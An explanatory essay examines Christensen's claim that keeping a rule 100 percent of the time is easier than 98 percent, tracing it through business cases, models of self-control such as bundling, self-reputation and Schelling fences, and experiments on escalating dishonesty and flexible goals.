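# Christensen's marginal cost argument: why keeping a rule 100 percent of the time may be easier than 98 percent

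## What did Christensen argue, and where did the argument come from?

Clayton Christensen was a Harvard Business School professor who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, which explains how small companies with cheap products overtake large established ones. He is also known for advising that it is easier to hold to a principle 100 percent of the time than 98 percent. He reasoned that people who think about breaking a rule "just this once" weigh only the marginal cost of that one breach, which is nearly always small, and miss what the breach leads to. Christensen applied the idea to personal integrity and business investment. Extending it to institutions that promise safety measures and then face competition is an inference from his work.

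The argument's terms come from accounting. Suppose a baker spent $20,000 last year fitting out a kitchen, and one evening a café calls after closing time to ask for an extra tray of rolls. The flour, the gas and an hour's work come to $30. That $30 is the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more step, excluding what the baker has already spent or built. The $20,000 is a sunk cost, because nothing the baker decides tonight can recover it. The full cost is everything the choice ends up costing, including the later choices it makes more likely. If the café now calls every Friday and the baker finds it awkward to refuse, the full cost of tonight's tray includes all those Friday evenings.

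Christensen's advice also depends on having a bright line, which is a rule so clear that any breach is unmistakable, such as "no alcohol" or "no basketball on Sundays". "Drink sensibly" is not a bright line, because a person can gradually come to drink far more than is sensible without noticing.

### From commandments to principles

Christensen told the story behind the slogan in June 2004, in a devotional talk at Brigham Young University–Idaho, a university run by his church, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Meridian Magazine printed a long extract from it after his death in January 2020. At sixteen he had promised God that he would never play basketball on a Sunday. Years later he was the starting center for an Oxford University team that had an undefeated season and reached the last four of the national tournament. He then saw that the final, in Bristol, was scheduled for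 a Sunday.

His coach told him to play just this once, make his peace with God afterwards and never do it again. The backup center had dislocated a shoulder in the semifinal, which made it even harder to refuse. Christensen went to his hotel room to pray for an exception and felt at once that he already knew the answer. He spent that Sunday at church in Bristol while his teammates played and won without him.

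In that talk, Christensen applied the lesson to religious commandments and said it had later helped him with temptations involving tithing and pornography. He said his life had turned out to be one long run of extenuating circumstances, and that crossing the line once would have made it much easier to cross again. The talk contains no economics. Thomas Monson, then president of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, kept the same religious wording when he retold the story in the church's *Keeping Commandments 100% of the Time* (2012).

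The economic argument appears in the version most people know. In 2010 the graduating class at Harvard Business School asked Christensen to speak about life after business school, and the talk became an article in *Harvard Business Review*. *How Will You Measure Your Life?* (Christensen, 2010) replaced "commandments" with "principles" and made the basketball story part of a warning about marginal costs. Finance courses teach managers to ignore sunk and fixed costs and compare only the marginal costs and revenues of each option. Christensen thought this habit misled companies and that people unconsciously applied it to right and wrong as well. He asked his students how to stay out of jail and offered this point as an answer. Two of the 32 people in his class of Rhodes scholars had spent time in jail, and Jeffrey Skilling of Enron had been his classmate at Harvard. The article leaves out the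 injured backup and the result of the final.

Christensen may well have taught the marginal cost argument before it appeared in print in 2010. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Best practices writ large* (2012), he had been giving MBA students an end-of-year talk of this kind for two decades.

Christensen wrote the 2012 book, which shares the article's title, with James Allworth, a former student and an atheist, and Karen Dillon, a former editor of *Harvard Business Review*. He wanted it to be useful to people who did not share his religion. The passage that appears in DailyGood's *Why 100% Is Easier Than 98%* again includes the injury and the victory. The coach's speech has changed (the coach now says he believes God will understand), which is unsurprising for a memory several decades old. The book also explains more sharply why the line matters: a moral boundary has power because the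 person never crosses it, and someone who has justified crossing it once has nothing left to stop them.

Keeping a rule 98 percent of the time is a strict standard. It allows about one breach a year of a weekly rule, or seven of a daily rule. Christensen described the final as one of several thousand Sundays in his life. If the total is 3,000, playing once would have left him with a record of 99.97 percent. Nobody measured these rates, and his main claim was that a near-perfect record does not stay near-perfect. He believed that if he had played that once, he would have done it "over and over" in later years.

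### Blockbuster and the sales force

*How Will You Measure Your Life?* (Christensen, Allworth and Dillon, 2012) uses Blockbuster and Netflix as a business example. In the late 1990s Blockbuster's stores dominated the American film rental market, and analysts estimated that 70 percent of its profits came from late fees. Netflix mailed DVDs to subscribers for a monthly fee. In 2002 a Blockbuster spokesperson dismissed online rental as "serving a niche market". Blockbuster declared bankruptcy in 2010, and by 2011 Netflix had almost 24 million customers. Christensen and his coauthors argue that Blockbuster followed textbook practice by judging the new business against the profitable one it already owned, whereas Netflix compared it with having no business at all.

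They generalize this with a puzzle from Christensen's consulting. He would tell executives facing a new low-cost rival that their sales force could not sell the new kind of product, and that they needed to create another. The executives would answer that he had no idea how much a sales force cost, yet the rivals hired one with far less money. Christensen explains that an established company can either build something new at full cost or extend what it has at marginal cost, and the second option nearly always looks cheaper. A newcomer has nothing to extend. When the old sales force then fails to sell the new product, the established company loses its market, which costs more than a new sales force would have.

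For the executives, "full cost" means the price of building from scratch, which they could get from a budget. The term is broader in the basketball story, where it means all the consequences of breaking a rule, which nobody can look up.

The Blockbuster history is also more complicated than the book's account. Shih and Kaufman (2014), in *Netflix in 2011*, a Harvard Business School teaching case, confirm that Blockbuster dismissed the threat in 2002. But they date Netflix's first profitable quarter to mid-2003, so the "36 percent profit margin" that the book gives for 2002 was presumably a margin before overheads. Blockbuster later responded with an online service, launched in 2004, that undercut Netflix's prices. In January 2005 it abolished late fees, giving up about $600 million of revenue a year. In 2006 it introduced Total Access, which let online subscribers swap their mailed DVDs in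 a store.

Blockbuster's online service very nearly succeeded. Blockbuster (2007) reported about 3.6 million online subscribers on July 1, 2007, up from 2.2 million at the end of 2006. Netflix lost 55,000 subscribers in the second quarter of 2007, the Portland Press Herald reported. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, later told the architect of the Blockbuster service, "You had us in checkmate", according to Commoncog's *How Blockbuster Nearly Killed Netflix*.

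Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* (2008), its annual report to regulators, put the cost of free in-store exchanges at about $140 million for 2007. Subscription revenue had more than doubled, yet operating income in the domestic business fell from $233.8 million to $61.1 million. Blockbuster pulled back after James Keyes became chief executive in July 2007, changing its pricing to target the subscribers who cost it the most and cutting its advertising for Total Access. His predecessor, John Antioco, maintained that the online service would have reached 10 million subscribers if the company had stuck with it. Korn Ferry's *How Blockbuster Became ‘House of Cards’* contrasts this with the view of Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at Emory University, that Blockbuster's costs per unit were higher than its rivals'.

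Some of this supports Christensen. The delay hurt Blockbuster, and Hastings said in 2005 that he was thankful the company had not entered four years earlier. One could also read the retreat of 2007 as marginal thinking, with managers protecting the stores because the stores still made money, but one could equally read it as a refusal to go on selling at a loss. Other evidence fits the theory less well, because using what a company already has is sometimes good business. The offer that did Netflix the most damage relied on Blockbuster's existing stores. Netflix likewise launched streaming as a cheap addition to its DVD subscriptions, and Hastings thought the existing brand and customer base were its only edge over start-ups.

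### Leeson and Barings

The book's moral example is Nick Leeson, who traded in Singapore for the British merchant bank Barings. Leeson made a fairly small error and hid the loss in an account that few people examined. To keep it hidden, he forged documents and misled auditors, and the losses grew to $1.3 billion. Barings collapsed in February 1995, and the Dutch group ING bought it for one pound. Twelve hundred people lost their jobs, and Leeson was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. The book says that after the first step there was "no longer a boundary where it suddenly made sense to ...".

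This is persuasive as a story about one man's slide, but it leaves out much of why the bank collapsed. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell cited the official inquiry, which blamed "a total management failure at Barings" alongside Leeson's concealed trading. Leeson both traded and worked in the back office that checked his trades, against the recommendations of the bank's internal auditors. His steps were also not all small. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* points out that he traded without authority for more than two years, but most of the losses came in 1995 and a quarter of them on a single day.

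Leeson also differed from the basketball player because he had to keep his losses hidden, so his first lie created a practical need for the next. After playing in a Sunday final, the player could go back to church the following week with nothing to cover up. If he broke the rule again, it would be for some other reason.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

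One is the precedent effect, in which one breach makes later breaches more likely. Christensen relied on this most heavily, in 2004 and afterwards, and gave brief reasons for it. In the 2004 talk, he paraphrased a verse from the Book of Mormon to say that the spirit that possesses people before they do something "just this once" still possesses them afterwards, so doing it again becomes much easier. In his own book, the reason is that a boundary no longer holds people back once they have justified crossing it. He supported both reasons with stories, not measurements.

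Another is that a settled rule saves the effort of deciding each time. This fits the word "easier" best, and *The Business of Life* (2013), a short summary of his ideas, presents the argument this way, with deciding early on 100 percent as better than assessing the risk of every "just this once". It could hold even if breaking the rule did not affect later behavior, because a person who allows exceptions has to judge each possible one. The basketball story only partly supports it. Christensen had a settled rule and still agonized, consulted his coach and prayed, though the rule ended his deliberation quickly once he put the question to himself.

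Christensen's remaining claim is that the final cost is higher than the cost people considered when they made the decision. Breaking a rule repeatedly is one way this can happen, but not the only one. In a late 2012 interview with strategy+business, *The Discipline of Managing Disruption*, he gave the example of parents who do their children's homework. The child gets a better mark that week but misses a small challenge that would have prepared them for larger ones, so even one evening of this has a cost the parents didn't consider.

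### Is marginal reasoning really at fault?

An economist can reply that none of this counts against marginal analysis. The marginal cost of a step is all the extra cost that the step brings about, and if playing one Sunday makes other Sundays harder to refuse, that belongs in the calculation. Written out, the value of making an exception is

*b* − *c* − Σ (Δ*p*ₜ × *L*ₜ)

where *b* is the benefit today, *c* is the direct cost today, Δ*p*ₜ is the increase in the chance of a breach on later occasion *t*, and *L*ₜ is the net loss from that later breach. Take some invented numbers. The final is worth 10 and the direct cost of playing is 2, so the exception looks like a gain of 8. Suppose that playing raises the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points on each of the next 50 Sundays, and that each later breach, for some forgettable match, is a net loss of 3. The later losses come to 50 × 0.10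 × 3 = 15, and the exception is now a loss of 7. If the increase is only 5 points, the later losses come to 7.5 and he should play, just about.

So the person who says "just this once" ignores Δ*p*, the increase in the probability of later breaches. How much this matters depends on the size of Δ*p*, which Christensen never estimated, and on whether the later breaches would be bad ones. If every future exception were as well justified as the first, making them more likely would do no harm.

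Christensen partly concedes the point. He wrote that ignoring sunk and fixed costs would be fine if the future resembled the past, so the mistake he identifies is in the forecast. His remaining objection is practical, and it seems to me the part of the argument more worth keeping.

The person estimating Δ*p* wants to play, and his coach and whole team are urging him to, so he has a motive to set it at zero. At sixteen, with no final coming up, he could make the rule without that pressure.

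The analogy with business is weaker. The executives went wrong by clinging to what they had built when circumstances changed, and Christensen told them to start afresh. His circumstances changed as a basketball player too, but the lesson he drew was to keep a decision he had made years before. In both cases, people can be misled by how little the next step seems to require. Beyond that, the business cases give little reason to think that a promise should have no exceptions.

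Even within business, the evidence for disruption theory is thin. The few published quantitative tests fail to confirm it and suggest that most managers respond effectively to potentially disruptive threats, according to *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Christensen replied that the statistical measures were too blunt and that case histories showed the pattern better. An article in EIX, an entrepreneurship publication, examines 77 such cases and argues that his advice to build a separate new organization ignores differences in what companies can do and whether the new market is worth winning.

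Christensen's case histories are a biased sample. Skilling, Leeson and Blockbuster came to his attention because they had ended in ruin, and anyone who looks back from ruin will find a first small step. Christensen never broke his own rule, so his belief that one exception would have led to many is a guess. It could be tested against people who broke a rule once, for something like a championship final, and then went back to keeping it, but they would have had little reason to tell a graduating class about it.

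## Why would one exception lead to more?

Three theories explain more fully than Christensen did why one exception might make the next more likely. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, attributes this to how people predict their own behavior. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole think a lapse changes what people believe about their willpower. The blogger Scott Alexander describes cases in which each step changes what people want. The theories overlap but differ on when an exception is safe.

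### Ainslie and bundling

Ainslie starts from the way a reward loses value when people have to wait for it. In people and many other species the loss is steep at first and then levels off. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, writes this as

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *V* is what the reward is worth now, *A* is what it would be worth with no delay, *D* is the delay and *k* is the person's impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting.

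Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and someone can have a reward of 6 now or a reward of 10 tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward is worth 10/(1 + 1) = 5 today, so the person takes the 6. Four days earlier, the person would have chosen the 10, because the 6 was then worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the 10 was worth 10/6 = 1.7. The preference flips twelve hours before the smaller reward arrives, and until then the person sincerely intends to wait.

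Pigeons have the same conflict. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, describe pigeons that consistently chose a small, immediate helping of food over a larger, later one. Some of them also pecked a key in advance when this removed the small helping as an option.

People have another way out, which is to treat today's choice as settling a whole series of similar choices. This is bundling. Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 a day later comes up on five days running, and the person values all of it on the first morning:

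| Day of choice | Take 6 that day | Wait for 10 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tomorrow | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| In two days | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| In three days | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| In four days | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 13.7 | 14.5 |

Waiting now has the higher total value, though the person is as impatient as ever. Giving in is still worth more today, but on the other four days both rewards are some way off, where the curve is flatter, and the larger reward is worth more. Waiting comes out ahead only if the series is long enough. With three choices, giving in still has the higher total (11 to 10.8). If the immediate reward were 7 instead of 6, waiting would not come out ahead until the series reached twelve choices.

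Bundling would do nothing for someone who discounted at a constant rate, as banks do and as standard economic theory assumes. Under this exponential discounting, a reward loses the same share of its remaining value with each day of delay. If the share is half, tomorrow's 10 is again worth 5 today, less than the 6 available now. Both rewards in each later pair shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 5 to 6 and adding them up cannot change which choice is worth more. Over five days, giving in is worth 11.6 and waiting is worth 9.7. A more patient person, for whom rewards lost only a tenth of their value each day, would value the 10 at 9 and wait every time. Neither person would change their mind as the reward drew near, so neither would need a rule.

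Not everyone seems to discount hyperbolically. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) acknowledges that in studies of adults' financial choices, an exponential curve fits about half the participants better than a hyperbolic one. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and learned ways to compensate. That would be consistent with the theory, but if he is wrong, bundling describes only some people.

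### Why "just this once" looks so good

The bundling argument so far leaves out an option. Someone facing the five choices can also take the 6 today and wait on the other four days. That plan is worth 6 + 9.5 = 15.5, which is more than keeping the rule throughout, and tomorrow it will look better again for the same reason. Ainslie fully accepts that giving in now and being strict ever after will always look better than keeping the rule, so something has to enforce the rule.

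Ainslie argues that people cannot simply decide today what they will do on later days. They have to predict it, and what they do today is the best evidence they have. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating over many rounds, but either can gain in a single round by cheating. In his comparison, the players are the same person on successive days. That person cannot punish their past self for breaking the rule, but may lose faith in the plan and break it again.

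Suppose that after a lapse the other four days either all hold or all fail, and that keeping the rule today guarantees that they hold. Those four days are worth 9.5 if they hold and 7.7 if they fail. If *q* is the chance that they hold after a lapse, the exception is worth

6 + 9.5*q* + 7.7(1 − *q*)

and this exceeds 14.5 only when *q* is above about 44 percent. A person who has an even chance of recovering should take the exception, and a person with one chance in three should not.

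Keeping the rule today has to raise the chance of later restraint by at least 56 percentage points, which is a large effect for one choice. But the required increase shrinks as the series grows, and over fifty daily choices with the same rewards, about 11 points is enough. So even a modest precedent effect could justify strictly keeping a rule meant to last for years, provided the person sees all those years as one series.

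John Monterosso, a psychologist who worked with Ainslie, devised a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She may as well smoke. The same is true if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today. Refusing the cigarette is worth the effort only if today's choice can affect whether she smokes later. In the five-day example, too, if the other four days are fixed, whether as successes or as failures, giving in today comes out ahead by 1.

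Some evidence suggests that expectations matter. In a 1977 experiment that Ainslie cites, alcoholic volunteers drank either punch containing alcohol or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This counts against a purely chemical account of why the first drink is dangerous, although craving in a laboratory is not a relapse.

A later experiment offers less support for Ainslie's theory. Economists gave 200 adults two long, boring tasks a week apart and asked them beforehand how much they intended and expected to do. The participants showed little awareness that they could learn anything about the second task from the first. Ainslie replies that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably did not think of their stated intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but his theory still has very little direct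 support.

### Why "no drinks" is steadier than "two drinks"

People can only treat today's choice as evidence if they can tell whether they kept the rule. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that a personal rule, which people set for themselves and nobody else enforces, needs a test with a clear yes or no answer. "No drinks" has one, but someone keeping to "two drinks" has to decide whether a large glass counts as one, and going from two drinks to three is about the same step as going from three to four. A tempted person can use any of this to argue that the next drink doesn't break the rule, and may not know the next morning whether it did. So Ainslie expects "no drinks" to be more stable, even for people who would be fine with two.

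His argument still permits some exceptions. A smoker might allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, because it comes once a year and she can't move it. But she could use "I've had a hard day" as an excuse most weeks. The birthday exception is safe as long as she can distinguish it from excuses that would come up too often.

A rule without exceptions may also take less effort to keep. Ainslie cites field studies of Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on board. Both groups reported no urge to smoke at those times and strong urges at others. He thinks the effort returns when a person has a plausible excuse, because they then have to decide whether it justifies an exception and worry that they decided wrongly. The flight attendants are weak evidence about personal rules, though, because they had little chance to smoke in the cabin anyway.

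### Bénabou and Tirole on self-reputation

If a lapse is evidence, it must tell the person something they don't already know. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, found Ainslie elusive on this point and built a model in which people forget how strong their past cravings were. In the moment, a dieter feels exactly how strong the craving is and finds out whether they can stand it. A month later, they remember eating the cake but not the strength of the craving. They end up judging their own willpower from their record, much as a stranger would, and this judgment is their self-reputation.

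The model covers two days. Each morning a person decides whether to try at all. Those who try meet a craving in the afternoon, and either hold out or give up. To put invented numbers on it, say that holding out all day is worth 10 after subtracting the discomfort, giving up in the afternoon is worth 4, and not trying is worth 3. In the morning, with pastries on the table, not trying *feels* worth 7. If *r* is the person's confidence that they are strong-willed enough to hold out, they will try only when

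10*r* + 4(1 − *r*) > 7

which means when *r* is above one half.

In the simplest version, only weak-willed people ever give up, so anyone who remembers a lapse on the first day sets *r* to zero and does not try on the second. This leaves them worse off, because trying and failing (4) is better than not trying (3). The prospect of that loss gives weak-willed people an added reason to hold out on the first day. The reason is stronger when a lapse would be hard to forget, and self-control is easier for people who start with more confidence because they have more confidence to lose. Forced good behavior does not build confidence, since a child whose parents leave them no choice learns nothing about their own willpower.

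When some days in the model are harder than others, a person looking back on a lapse has to work out whether they were weak or the day was exceptional. Under what Bénabou and Tirole call a flexible rule, people give in only on very hard days, and those lapses do not count against them. Under a bright-line rule, every lapse counts as weakness. Weak-willed people then behave better on ordinary days, but strong-willed people hold out even on days when they would do better to give in.

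Sometimes weak-willed people give in even on ordinary days, regardless of the rule. Strong-willed people may still force themselves through the hardest days to prove that they are not weak. Bénabou and Tirole call this a compulsive rule, which has the drawbacks of rigidity without improving discipline. Their examples are the miser, the workaholic and the anorexic. In the model, such people are afraid of caring too little about the future, so they restrain themselves even when the benefit doesn't justify the hardship. To an observer, they seem to care too much about the future. This is most likely among people with low confidence in themselves. A person with such a rule might even be better off forgetting their lapses.

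Ainslie and Monterosso raise a similar worry, based on clinical experience. People who rely heavily on rules have a motive not to notice when they break them, which is how someone on a strict diet can gain weight without understanding why. They may also protect the wider rule by giving up on one part of it. A dieter who decides that they can never stop a doughnut binge once it has begun can keep their general opinion of their willpower, but will then finish the box every time they start one.

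When Bénabou and Tirole published the model, they noted that no study had focused directly on whether self-reputation is what makes personal rules work, so they relied on findings consistent with that idea. For instance, shoppers remember their recent spending much better when they pay by check, which makes them write the amount down, than when they pay by credit card. Writing the amount down also made them less inclined to buy more. Remembering their spending could have disciplined them, but the shoppers could equally have had a better idea of how much money they had left.

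### Gandhi's pills

Ainslie's smoker and Bénabou and Tirole's dieter still want the same thing after a lapse, but they have lost confidence that they will get it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander dropped the assumption that a person's goals stay the same after a lapse.

Suppose that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he does not want people to die. Then suppose the pill would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 percent. He would still not kill anyone, and he could give the million to charity, so he accepts. The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95 percent. But after five pills, the man deciding whether to take a sixth cares a little less about pacifism and sees no great harm in going down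 to 90 percent. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is willing to kill anyone.

Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a conspicuous stopping point on a slippery slope that someone chooses in advance and then defends. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. The oath may not be enough, since at 95 percent he would like to swear a new one at 90. So he might also give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

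In Alexander's other example, which involves no pills, he is playing a computer game and means to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes look very attractive and would lose him hardly any sleep, and the same is true again at 12:10. Because he discounts hyperbolically, the passing of time changes his preferences, as the pill does in the first example. If he settles on midnight early in the evening, he can see the choice as one between stopping then and probably playing all night, which is the same idea as bundling. Midnight works as a limit because it is a round number, whereas at 12:01 he would struggle to make 12:10 feel like a boundary.

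One exception can also lead to more because fewer people are left to object, even if nobody changes their mind. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each followed by 1 percent of the population, and a hostile atheist bloc of 49 percent. Together the religions can outvote the atheists. Once they have let the government ban three of them, the remaining 48 percent cannot.

### What a good reason is worth

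These accounts make different predictions about an exception made for a good reason. Suppose someone who has not drunk for a year has champagne at a sister's wedding and writes down why. If lapses do harm by changing what people believe about themselves, the note should help, because the person can later use it to tell whether they were weak or the occasion was special. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people with enough confidence can keep a flexible rule if they can always tell a real excuse from an invented one. If they never can, they fail to keep the flexible rule and become either more indulgent or more rigid.

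The note has to be honest, but its writer has a motive to fudge it. Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can still work if inventing a convincing entry takes enough effort. People then write up their good days and leave the bad ones blank, so the blank pages reveal the lapses. Ainslie's birthday example suggests that the reason must also be rare. A sister's wedding qualifies, but the extenuating circumstances Christensen describes come up too often.

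Keeping perfect notes would not protect Gandhi. He knows exactly why he took each pill, and $1 million for charity is an excellent reason, but each pill still makes him less reluctant to kill. If one exception leads to more by changing what a person wants, having a good reason for it gives much less protection, and may do harm by making the exception easier to make.

One way to tell whether a lapse changed someone's beliefs or their values is to ask them afterward. If their beliefs changed, they still want to be sober but doubt that they can manage it, and a few good weeks ought to restore their confidence. Someone whose values have changed expects to drink again, doesn't much mind, and has no wish to get the old rule back, so any protection has to be in place beforehand, like the friend holding Gandhi's possessions. A real lapse could easily change both to some degree. Christensen never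 separated the two, and his account of one exception leading to many is consistent with either.

Alexander also puts his fence in a different place from Christensen's line. Gandhi takes five pills and keeps $5 million, whereas a rule like Christensen's would forbid the first pill. Alexander finds it odd to refuse that pill, given how little it would change. But the fifth pill is no different from the fourth or the sixth, while "no pills" is about as obvious as a boundary can be. Gandhi gives up that natural stopping point when he takes some of the money, so he has to rely on his friend.

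Some rules have survived an exception. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much trouble, and suggests that tradition has made the exception a new stopping point. His other example, that free speech does not cover shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, is less reassuring. As a commenter on the essay noted, it comes from a Supreme Court opinion of the First World War era that upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed pamphlets against conscription. The court used an uncontroversial exception to justify one that many people would dispute.

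## What do experiments say about strict rules and rules with slack?

If bundling works as Ainslie describes, people should be more patient when one choice settles a whole series. Kirby and Guastello tested this in 2001 with students, who chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, either week by week or once for five weeks. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes three versions of the procedure. In the "free" version, people chose separately each time. In the "suggested" version, they also chose separately, but the researchers told them at the start that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. In the "forced" version, the first choice fixed all the others. People were more patient in the suggested version than in the free one, and most patient in the forced one. Three of the four bundling experiments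 in the review had positive results.

We can learn little about personal rules from the forced version, because a person who has made a binding choice faces no temptation in week three. The suggested version is closer to a personal rule. One sentence about the future was enough to make people more patient, as Ainslie would expect, although some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and chosen accordingly.

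Khan and Dhar (2007) got the opposite result in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* when they told people about a future choice without linking it to the present one. They had 80 undergraduates choose a free film rental from a list of worthy films and forgettable, entertaining ones. Half knew they would choose again the following week. In that group, 80 percent took an entertaining film, against 57.5 percent of those who expected only one choice. Khan and Dhar argue that people felt less guilty now because they assumed they would pick something worthy next time. Another of their experiments showed that such predictions were too optimistic.

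This experiment reproduced "just this once" thinking. Seeing a choice as one of many helps only if people also believe that today's choice predicts their later ones. However, the students had no rule to keep, and their choice of film had few consequences.

### Does small dishonesty grow?

*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on this question, by Neil Garrett and colleagues. Participants advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. The participants had a better picture of the jar, and in some rounds they earned more if the partner guessed too high. Over 60 trials, the exaggerations of the 55 participants in the main experiment grew when lying earned them money, but not when it cost them money. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies grew when only the liar benefited, but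 not when only the partner did.

Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to a lie of a given size as the lies accumulated. A larger drop in the response predicted a larger increase in the size of the next lie. Engelmann and Fehr say dishonesty grew gradually and by a small amount, and think the link to emotion needs firmer evidence, such as measurements of arousal.

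One of Garrett's coauthors, Dan Ariely, also coauthored a 2012 paper on signing honesty declarations. The journal retracted that paper in 2021 after other researchers found fabricated data in it. Ariely has denied fabricating anything. The retraction makes independent tests of the jar experiment more valuable, though it isn't evidence against that experiment.

Those tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) asked 40 people to roll a die in private 90 times and report the results for money, while also memorizing strings of letters. Honest reports would average about 3.5, but the reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so lying, if anything, declined. A second experiment with 46 people included a condition that paid for one randomly chosen roll, as Garrett's had, and lying again did not change significantly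 over time. Garrett's experiment did not use the memory task or the die, so this is not a direct failure to replicate it. But lying did not increase, even though participants had plenty of room to lie more.

How people are paid may affect whether their lying grows over time. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, gave 76 students 20 rounds of a dice game. Lying became more common over the rounds among students paid for one random round, but rose and then fell among those paid for every round. In further studies that paid for every round, lying kept growing only among people dissatisfied with their pay. Wu and colleagues forced their fitted curves to start from no lying at "round zero", which builds in an early rise, but a separate analysis also found different patterns in the two payment groups. Their result for random payment still conflicts with that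 of Reis and colleagues.

Other experiments have varied whether temptation grows gradually or arrives all at once. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence from four studies that dishonesty escalates. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students marked their own math problems and paid themselves from an envelope. One group's rate per correct answer rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50 over three rounds. Another group earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third earned $2.50 throughout. The group whose rate rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others.

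This supports the idea that people get used to small steps, but Christensen's claim is slightly different. The students on $2.50 throughout also had two earlier chances to cheat, yet they ended up less dishonest. The difference seems to have come from the temptation growing slowly.

By contrast, players in the bribery experiments in Köbis and colleagues' *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) were more likely to commit severe bribery when the chance came suddenly than when they had already given a smaller bribe. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes an experiment in which 86 students each played the head of a construction company. Some could invite an official to a banquet and later pay for the official's vacation, while others could offer the vacation immediately. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the second group. If 20 percent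 of the first group had paid for the vacation, that ratio would mean about 55 percent of the second group did. The pattern held in four experiments, including one in which players earned real money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. So guarding against small bribes would not have protected these players from committing severe bribery.

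In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) looked for people who end up cheating all the time. Participants judged which side of a box contained more dots, and one side paid ten times as much as the other whether or not the answer was right. By the end, 19 of 36 students in the first experiment and 15 of 78 in the second were always giving the better-paid answer. However, some of these transitions began within the first few trials, and at least one began on the first, so those people showed little or no gradual slide into cheating.

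A third experiment, with 79 people, tested a way to reduce cheating. When the screen showed participants their running earnings, 45 percent became continuous cheaters, compared with 10 percent when it showed how often they had chosen each side. This result fits Bénabou and Tirole's view that a visible record helps people control themselves, and it didn't require a stricter rule.

None of these experiments isolates the effect Christensen described, in which one breach causes the next. To do that, researchers would have to get a random half of their participants to break a rule once and then compare the two halves. The dishonesty studies varied payments, opportunities or feedback and let people decide when to start cheating.

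### Slack in a step-count goal

Diet researchers have come closer to that test. Sharif and Shu, in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, cite a 1976 experiment by Janet Polivy in which dieters ate a snack before being offered ice cream. Those who were told the snack was high in calories then ate more ice cream than those who were told it was low, though the calories were the same. Believing they had broken the diet made them give up on it for the time being, which psychologists call the "what-the-hell" effect. Sharif and Shu also cite an industrial laundry that introduced attendance awards, where workers with good records became less punctual than before once they had missed a single day.

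Both cases support Christensen's belief that one breach leads to more. They also show the danger of a rule that one bad day can ruin. An emergency reserve, which allows a number of exceptions set in advance with a small penalty for using each, might keep a bad day from ruining the rule.

In *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves*, Sharif and Shu compared strict and flexible step goals in a five-week field experiment at an American university. In the first week, students and staff walked as usual and recorded their steps. The researchers then set each person a daily goal 20 percent above their average and randomly assigned the 273 people who completed that week to four groups. The "hard" group had to meet the goal seven days a week and the "easy" group five. The other two groups also aimed for seven days, but one could use two emergency skips each week and the other could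 use eight over the four weeks. Twenty-eight people dropped out or failed to keep records.

| Weekly goal | Days met per week | Met the goal the day after a miss | Perfect weeks out of four | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 7 days | 2.83 | 37% | 0.23 | 6,678 |
| Easy: 5 days | 3.11 | 44% | 0.10 | 6,662 |
| 7 days, 2 skips a week | 4.00 | 55% | 0.40 | 7,754 |
| 7 days, 8 skips in total | 3.82 | 48% | 0.49 | 7,981 |

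The easy goal and the goal with two weekly skips required the same amount of walking, but people with the skips walked more than people with the easy goal. They also had at least as many weeks in which they met the target on all seven days as people with the hard goal, although the differences between these two groups were not statistically significant.

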